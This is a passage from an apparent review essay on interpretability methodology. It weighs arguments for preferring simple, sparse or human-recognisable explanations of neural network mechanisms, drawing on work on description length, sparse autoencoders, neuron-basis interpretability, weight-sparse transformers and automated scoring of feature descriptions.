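We might rule out the list because it is wasteful, but the other two codes waste nothing and correspond to different beliefs. The set code assigns equal probability to every circuit size, so a particular small circuit gets far more probability than a particular medium-sized one. The one-bit code assigns equal probability to every circuit, and since most possible circuits contain about half the edges, 200 edges is an extremely improbable size. A researcher who says only that a circuit is "simpler" has not specified which of these beliefs they are assuming.

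How researchers draw the network can also change which of two circuits looks simpler. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges, while *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses one with 10,296. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each position in the text its own edges, for an average of about 593,000 on one version of the name-completion task. Naming one edge therefore takes from 11 to 19 bits, depending on the graph. These figures do not translate directly into the number of bits needed to describe a whole circuit, because an edge in one graph is not the same thing as an edge in another.

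The choice of code matters less when the evidence favors one explanation. The standard minimum description length principle adds the bits needed to describe an explanation to the bits needed to correct its errors. If the 201st edge saves a hundredth of a bit of correction per prompt, the savings offset the bits needed to describe it after about 730 prompts under the set code and 1,500 under the list code. In an exact tie, the edge saves nothing, however many prompts are used.

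### Why a simpler mechanism might be the true one

The best argument for simplicity doesn't assume that the world, or the network, is simple. Suppose mechanism A predicts the results of ten ablations exactly. Mechanism B includes three backup routes, each of which may be present or absent, and each of the eight combinations predicts a different pattern of results. The experiments match A's prediction, and one version of B fits them equally well. But before the experiments, the probability under B as a whole was divided among eight patterns. If it was divided evenly, the observed pattern had a probability of 1/8 under B and 1 under A. The evidence therefore favours A over B by eight to one, even if the two started out equally plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the related virtue of precision, which measures how strongly an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes.

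This argument counts against flexible explanations, which are not necessarily large ones. A 400-edge circuit specified before the experiments makes predictions as sharp as those of a 40-edge circuit. In practice, though, search algorithms choose edges to fit the results, and there are vastly more possible 400-edge circuits than 40-edge ones, so larger circuits usually do come from more flexible families.

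The argument also depends on giving A the same prior as all eight versions of B together. A critic could instead give each version of B the same prior as A. The version that fits would then be as probable as A after the experiments. So the argument explains why a flexible theory deserves less credit for fitting the results, but it cannot determine how much prior probability a particular version should have.

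Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new data. A common explanation is that training favours simple functions. If so, this is another reason to prefer simple mechanisms, because the preference would match the process that produced the network.

Yang and colleagues provide some support for this. They imagine Alice sending the labels of a set of training images to Bob, who already has the images, the untrained network and the training procedure. Alice sends the labels in batches, and after each batch both train the network on all the labels sent so far. She uses its predictions to encode the next batch, so a network that learns quickly needs fewer bits. The "regret" is the number of extra bits this takes compared with using the fully trained network from the start. Yang and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit their training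 data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. On two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, regret had a correlation of more than 0.9 with how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images.

That is good evidence that compressibility and generalisation go together, although Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor applies to networks with far more parameters than they need. The argument has a bigger gap when it is used to choose between mechanisms, because a bias towards simple *functions* concerns what a network outputs, and equally supported mechanisms often compute the same function in different ways. The 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained all did the parity task perfectly, but their smallest circuits ranged from two to four units.

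*Circuit Condensation* gives a more direct reason to doubt that training finds the smallest mechanism. It describes further training of GPT-2 small to concentrate each behaviour in fewer edges. Circuits for name completion needed 256 to 400 edges to reach 95% accuracy before this training, and a median of 58 afterwards. The architecture could therefore have done the task with far fewer edges than it used after ordinary training. A defender of simplicity could reply that GPT-2 has to do thousands of tasks, and that sharing parts between them may make the whole model simpler while making each circuit larger. That may be right, but it would undermine the usual practice of looking for the smallest circuit for one task at a time.

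### From sparsity to description length

Taken to an extreme, the preference for SAEs with few active latents (dictionary entries) gives a useless result, a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in the data, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed minimising description length instead. If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and it takes B bits to state how active each one is, then describing one activation takes at most about

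L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A larger dictionary can lower L₀, the number of active latents, but identifying each active latent takes more bits. For one SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per activation value, the formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the model's 768 activation values directly takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits where their formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison favors it because it loses some information and the alternatives do not.

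They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with the same reconstruction error throughout. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Minimising description length and maximising sparsity can also lead to different choices about whether to split a feature. Suppose features A and B each occur 10% of the time, independently. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting always makes the SAE sparser, in this case lowering the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19. But under the coding scheme that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the two features occur together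 8% of the time instead, splitting lowers the description length to 0.685 bits. Splitting therefore shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough.

Parameter decomposition tries to describe the weights that carry out a network's computation, whereas SAEs describe the activations that result from it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, VPD, which builds on two methods published in 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. All three methods split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They look for components that are each simple, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

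Bushnaq and colleagues show why a short description of each input is not enough. We could invent a separate component for every training example, tune it to give the right output on that example, and call it unnecessary on all the others. Each example would then need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. To rule this out, they require that removing any combination of the unnecessary components leaves the output unchanged. The stochastic method tested random combinations, and VPD also searches for the most damaging ones.

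Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 components, of which an average of 205, about 2%, were needed at each position in the text. With only the needed components kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Some of the components that VPD classed as unnecessary can still change the output drastically. When the researchers searched for a damaging combination of them to remove, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions were from the original's, reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because it could rule out short descriptions that are accurate in almost every case, but they have no definite answer to how much is enough.

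Researchers who split a network's weights into simple components say that the field still lacks a principled measure of how simple a component is. They use two rules as stand-ins. The first restricts each component to a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. This prevents the whole network from counting as a single component. But a rank-one matrix can still combine several unrelated mechanisms, so the second rule penalises components that are needed too often. Together, the rules favour a short description of the weights used on an input, which is not the same as a short description of the computation.

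### Simple for the network and simple for us

What is simple for a network might not be simple in a human language. For the network described earlier that outputs the larger of two numbers, the shortest account in English or Python is "check which number is larger, and output that one". Researchers who preferred short descriptions would have favoured this account, but it failed the interchange test.

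In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of simplicity in a measure they call compositional description length. It is the sum of a representation cost (the bits needed to describe a model's parts and how they connect) and an interpretation cost (the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts). Rewriting a model in simpler parts improves the explanation only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. For example, replacing linear parts with non-linear ones could shorten the description but give people a worse explanation.

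The interpretation cost varies from person to person, so Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on lowering the representation cost. They suggest a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as the interpretation cost, any rewriting that shortens the description will improve the explanation. But this assumes that what is simple for the network is also simple for people, which is what we wanted to test. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code reflects a prior belief, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system.

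The method also allows a rewritten model to differ slightly from the original, as long as its overall outputs stay close. A model that reaches the same outputs by different steps could meet that condition, so a shorter description might describe a different mechanism.

### When simplicity cannot decide, and when it misleads

Méloux and colleagues object that simplicity often fails to break the tie. It did not single out one explanation in their small logic networks, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to reject an entirely different account. Rival explanations may also differ very little. In one network, they found two XOR formulas that each use three ANDs and ORs in total, but one has a single NOT and the other has two. The first is simpler if each NOT adds complexity. In a neural network, however, a NOT adds almost none because it only requires reversing the sign of a weight,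 so the formulas are tied again.

A Bayesian could answer that simplicity sets the odds of an explanation without ruling any out, and that one extra node might deserve only a small penalty. Simplicity also sometimes does better than it did in those networks. He and colleagues studied five language models that differ only in random seed. In each model, just one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed their test, and no single head did. This result identifies where the model carries the answer, but not what algorithm it follows.

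Simplified explanations can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, even when they match the model on familiar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part of the model that finds the opening bracket by reducing its vectors to as few as four dimensions. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The compressed vectors mostly kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original used.

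A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the most relevant bracket, the simplified version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone using it to predict the original's behaviour there would have been too optimistic.

A similar problem appears in models that complete computer code. After training on Java, the simplified and original models agreed more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, although agreement was about the same on more deeply nested Java. The largest differences came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

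Supporters of description length can fairly reply that the two accounts were no longer equally supported once the extra inputs were tested. Errors add to an explanation's description length, and the four-dimensional account made many on unfamiliar brackets. Friedman and colleagues also changed only one component at a time in small models, and they suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of the gap. But a team that had tested only familiar strings would have seen two accounts that fitted almost equally well, and if it preferred the simpler one, it would have chosen the account that failed on new patterns.

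## The case for preferring sparse explanations

Sparse explanations use only a few parts on any one input. The main reason to expect them to be true is superposition, a theory of how networks store information.

### Three features in two neurons

The theory holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

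A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by that feature's coordinates and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the other two. If the layer sets negative results to zero, all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, their directions partly cancel, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel completely, and the two neurons have the same values as when no features are present.

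The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, that rises to 50%. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two features by multiplying the overlap of their directions, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. For A and B, the interference is −0.5 × 0.0001 × 1 = −0.00005 when the features are rare and −0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.125 when they are common, 2,500 times as much.

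Neither neuron in the example stands for one feature. The first goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C. Researchers had found neurons in real networks that seemed just as mixed. Anthropic (2023) cited one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. The alternative was to train an SAE to recover the underlying directions.

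### What the penalty selects

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common training objective for SAEs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the network's activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and z lists how active each latent is. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. In the other term, ‖z‖₁ is the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active latents on each input.

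Reconstruction alone cannot identify the right dictionary, even in the two-neuron example. A rival dictionary could reverse all three directions, to −A, −B and −C. Because A, B and C add up to zero, A equals (−B) + (−C). The original dictionary describes an input containing A with one latent, while the rival uses two, which could be labeled "not B" and "not C". Both dictionaries reconstruct every possible activation perfectly, but the penalty favors the original because the rival needs twice as much latent activity whenever a single feature is present.

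*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in Bayesian terms, the reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior. Each extra unit of latent activity multiplies the prior probability by e^−λ. If λ is 0.01, this hardly matters for one input, but over 10,000 inputs these weak preferences add up to odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 against the reversed dictionary.

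That certainty is misplaced if the belief is wrong. Suppose A, B and C always occur in pairs. An input with A and B then produces the vector −C, which the reversed dictionary describes with one latent and the true dictionary with two. The same penalty now favors the wrong dictionary just as strongly. Costa and Tolooshams review the theory of when training can recover the true dictionary. The classical proofs typically assume that features are active independently and that their directions overlap little. Later work has found cases where recovery fails because too many features are active at once, or because different dictionaries satisfy the objective equally well.

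### Why the world might look sparse

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have a plausible reason to expect sparse features. Peng and colleagues point out that a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts, while a single sentence or image usually contains very few. A sentence about the Byzantine Empire, for example, seldom also concerns meningitis. If a network tracks what is in its input, most of its features should be inactive most of the time.

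The method has also produced useful features. Early SAEs trained on images learned to detect edges, and SAEs trained on a small language model found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Researchers have since used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it. SAEs were less useful when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than those built directly on the model's activations. SAEs also did worse than prompting or further training at making a model produce text about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are good for discovering concepts nobody had specified but less good for acting on known ones.

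That is a sensible guide to when an SAE is worth training, but discovering something with one is a weak test of whether its dictionary matches the network's own. If a latent tracks protests and predicts clicks, the activations contain information about protests, but the model might store it along a different direction or in a group of features that includes this one.

### Assumptions in the architecture

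The SAE's architecture adds its own assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions behind three common versions by examining which region of activation space can activate a single latent. For a latent to represent exactly one feature, that region has to match the region where the feature occurs.

| Architecture | Latents that stay active | What it assumes about features |
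|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a positive signal | A flat boundary separates each feature from the others |
| JumpReLU | All whose signal exceeds a threshold | The same as ReLU |
| TopK | The K strongest | Features differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. This suits a feature that is either absent or present, but not one that corresponds to a medium value along some direction, because a single boundary cannot exclude both low and high values. In a TopK SAE the latents compete, so each latent's region is more like a wedge and can have more flexible boundaries. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every input. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent truth along one dimension and the days of the week in two, and a fixed number of latents cannot adapt to both.

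The researchers tested three sparse autoencoder (SAE) architectures on artificial data and on activations from real models, and report that each systematically missed features that broke its assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and for features of different dimensions, and it found some of the features the others missed. Different SAEs often reach similar sparsity and reconstruction error, so a team that compares only those two scores would see a tie and might choose the architecture by habit.

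### Treating each word as unrelated to the last

All these versions also make the same assumptions about text. An SAE processes one token at a time, and its training objective adds up the penalties across tokens. Lubana and colleagues prove that this amounts to a prior under which the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token. Under this prior, the number of active latents also follows the same distribution everywhere in a text.

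Language models violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues could predict up to 80% of the variance in the activations at one token from those at the previous 500. The activations also occupied steadily more dimensions as a text went on, presumably because the model has more information to represent by the end of a story than at the start.

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits the activations at each token into a weighted combination of what came before and whatever is new. Only the new part has to be sparse. Researchers trained it and several standard SAEs on a billion token activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. On stories it explained 73% of the variance, against 72% for the best standard SAE, and on web text and code the two scored the same. The scores are nearly tied, so the decompositions have to be compared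 on other grounds.

The predictable part divided stories into events, while standard SAEs tended to group tokens by the word itself, so that one "and" resembled another wherever it occurred. Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE latents followed the misleading one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part's similarity to the slowly changing component of the model's activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the SAEs.

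Some of this follows from the design, since a combination of earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the model is doing. The sentences with misleading readings are better evidence, because smoothness alone would not produce the right grammar. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method also has a prior, which is that the *new* information at each token is independent of the rest. Still, the comparison shows that two methods can reconstruct a model almost equally well but lead to quite different conclusions about what it represents.

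### Curved families of concepts

Days, ages, temperatures and colours vary along a range or around a cycle, and models seem to store them that way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for such concepts lie along smooth curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they gradually moved the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's answers also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

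An SAE could represent the circle of weekdays with a few latents that together give a position in the circle's plane, or with seven latents, one for each day. The second option is sparser because only one latent is active at a time, but it doesn't encode that Wednesday comes before Thursday. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per day even when the network represents the days as a circle.

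Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised SAE can find the small group if its reconstruction is accurate enough, its dictionary contains the right directions, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap too much. For a shape that needs k dimensions, the overlap must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The three directions in the two-neuron example overlap by 0.5, so they would not meet this condition. In practice, the SAEs they examined had many narrow latents for some parts of a curve and several redundant ones for others, so they produced neither the small group nor a clean list.

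Two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different dictionaries. One possible explanation is that an SAE can divide a single object, such as a circle, into segments in many ways that are about equally sparse and accurate. On this view, sparsity doesn't favor one dictionary over another because both divide the same object rather than offering rival explanations. Bhalla and colleagues suggest recovering the object afterwards by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, though they add that latents with mixed roles make this unreliable.

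### Features that are nearly always on

Most SAEs also learn some latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers often suspected that these dense latents were artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the dense latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore seem to come from the model's activations, not the training procedure.

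Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track how far the current token is into a sentence or paragraph, which matters at almost every token, while others promote words that begin with a given letter. Removing one particular pair made the model's next-word predictions more confident, apparently because the pair affects how the model rescales its activations before producing its output.

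The strangest pairs of latents change their meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one member of such a pair, then asked a second language model which topic the continuation matched. The answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when this judge saw examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If these latents work like temporary labels for whatever is under discussion, a dictionary that gives each latent a fixed meaning cannot describe them.

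Dense latents are exceptions to the idea that only a few things matter at a time. The SAEs learned them anyway because the sparsity penalty discourages dense features without ruling them out, and the improvement in reconstruction outweighed the penalty. The greater risk is that researchers will later discard these latents because they don't look like proper features.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

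The argument for SAEs began with the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for such neurons. For example, a network with as many features as neurons could store its features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, as in the rotated two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues.

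Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that this evidence had mostly been misread. The famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire extra meanings by extending an existing one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

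Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata stresses that the new figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

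In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks mixed only when judged by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

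The 1% figure does not confirm the 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still have several unrelated functions in different texts. Tests of usefulness support the same conclusion as the two measurements, but more weakly. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Single neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

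*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a test of how much a model's behaviour depends on its strongest neurons. The test used a version of Qwen that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

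*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a pseudonymous group, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire had tested, the share rose to 12% once the group counted an always-active expert that Goodfire had left alone. Even if each neuron is readable, a full account of one prediction in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

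Other critics object to the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neurons could be readable even if Hilton is right, since researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do together.

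Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, so sparsity is no reason to prefer one over the other. But neurons have the advantage that the network applies its non-linear step to each one separately, so rotating their values before that step would change what the network computes. This makes neurons real parts of the calculation in a way that an SAE's latents might not be. Each neuron is still not necessarily a complete feature, because later layers may respond to combinations of neurons.

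### Networks trained to be sparse

The preference for sparse explanations cannot mislead researchers if a network is sparse by construction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

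One of these circuits controls whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at each token, one for whether it is an opening quotation mark and one for which type it is. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The model still did the task almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value, and it did badly without the circuit. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

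At a given size, sparser models predict text less well, and Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely to match the best ordinary ones, so the value of the method depends on what researchers can learn from it about ordinary networks.

The sixteenfold difference in circuit size doesn't show whether the sparse and ordinary networks use the same procedure. According to the theory of superposition, an ordinary network approximates a much larger sparse one by having computations share neurons. The sparse circuit might therefore be the ordinary one with its computations separated. But ordinary training might also produce a different, more spread-out procedure, which would make the ordinary network's circuits larger too.

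Gao and colleagues have one result that suggests sparse and ordinary models share a procedure. Another of their circuits determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary, non-sparse models of similar ability. This result supports the view that both kinds of model count by averaging, but any model that counted this way would have the same weakness, however many weights it used.

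The evidence from single weights is less encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that people can state and check, and that the same is not true of ordinary models. Sparse training creates this property, so researchers cannot assume that an ordinary network has it.

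Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the ordinary model's outputs even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. This is stricter than matching outputs alone, because the intermediate states have to correspond too. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the method assumes from the start that the ordinary model's activations have a sparse description. Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

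## The case for preferring concepts people recognise

Researchers build sparse models hoping that people will find them easier to understand, and they often check this by testing whether anyone can name what activates each part. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only its most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. GPT-4o-mini described what activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used only that description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width, compared with 50% expected by chance.

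Peng and colleagues define a feature as interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, and they identify concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. A team with two equally accurate dictionaries will therefore tend to choose the one whose latents are easier to describe. That choice is more likely to be right only if networks tend to compute with concepts that people can describe.

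### Scoring a description automatically

People can check a few dozen latents by hand, but an SAE may have millions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons and to test the descriptions, and later methods follow the same steps.

One latent that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in a Pythia model shows how automated descriptions are written and scored. A program runs the model on a large amount of text and collects passages that strongly activate the latent. These mention *The Black Arrow*, the Black Panthers and "Political Black America". A language model reads them and writes a description, which here says that the latent detects the colour black, often modifying a noun or a product. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new passages, and the program compares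 the predictions with the real activations. This latent scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The description nevertheless names the wrong concept. The latent fires on the word "Black", including in the names of a political party and a card game, and a judge looking for the colour will pick out the same passages. Low scores can mislead too. All five sample passages for another latent mention Procter & Gamble, which a person would see at once, but the model-generated description mentions only short fragments of words and scored 0.713.

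The prediction task varies between studies. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate a neuron's activations and compared them with the real ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced cheaper tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In "detection", the judge picks out the passages that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the judge decides whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate the latent. EleutherAI, which released the software, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

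Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Sparse Transformer* used ten active and ten inactive passages for each neuron, so guessing gives 50%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, used ten random passages and four that activate the latent. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge who always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time.

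### Why a network might share our concepts

One practical reason to prefer recognisable concepts is that people have to understand an account of a model before they can find mistakes in it or use it to predict when the model will fail. If two mechanisms are equally supported, a team loses no accuracy by publishing the one its readers can use, though this doesn't make that mechanism more likely to be true.

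Training gives a better reason to believe explanations that use concepts people recognise. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and what they wrote depended on the distinctions they drew. A model that tracks whether a letter is a complaint or a thank-you note will predict the next sentence better than one that does not. Human concepts are therefore good candidates for features, at least when they help with prediction and the network can compute them.

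This argument is weaker for the middle of a network than for its ends. A language model takes in and puts out human words, but its intermediate steps could depend on quantities that have no familiar name. In its summary of the GPT-4 project, OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Hewitt and colleagues that machines do have such concepts.

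People may be able to learn some concepts they don't yet recognise. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that concepts extracted from a machine helped chess grandmasters play better, and they suggest that researchers may need to invent words for what they find. Preferring concepts that people *could* learn would exclude far fewer mechanisms than preferring concepts they already have. Automated scoring enforces the narrower preference, because the model that writes the descriptions has to keep them short and use existing words.

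### Whether the network uses the concept

A concept can be useful to people even if the network doesn't compute with it. Suppose a network stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and uses only those three amounts in its later steps. An SAE could still learn a latent that fires on turquoise. The label "turquoise" would perfectly predict when the latent fires, and a designer might find it helpful, but the network would have no separate variable for turquoise.

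In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that fires on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would get the same score in both cases. To choose between them, a researcher would have to change the neuron's value and see what happens to the capital letters.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about scores in general. A high score is evidence that a description is associated with a latent's activity, but that association doesn't establish that the latent affects the model's output. They also share Sharkey and colleagues' concern about projecting human concepts onto a network. In topic modelling, an older method that sorts words into clusters, a label can make an arbitrary cluster seem meaningful.

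### Similar scores for trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score depends on anything the network has learned. Their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

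| Version | Where its weights come from |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | The original model, saved before any training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token |

As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never had the same representation twice. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to describe them and test the descriptions by fuzzing.

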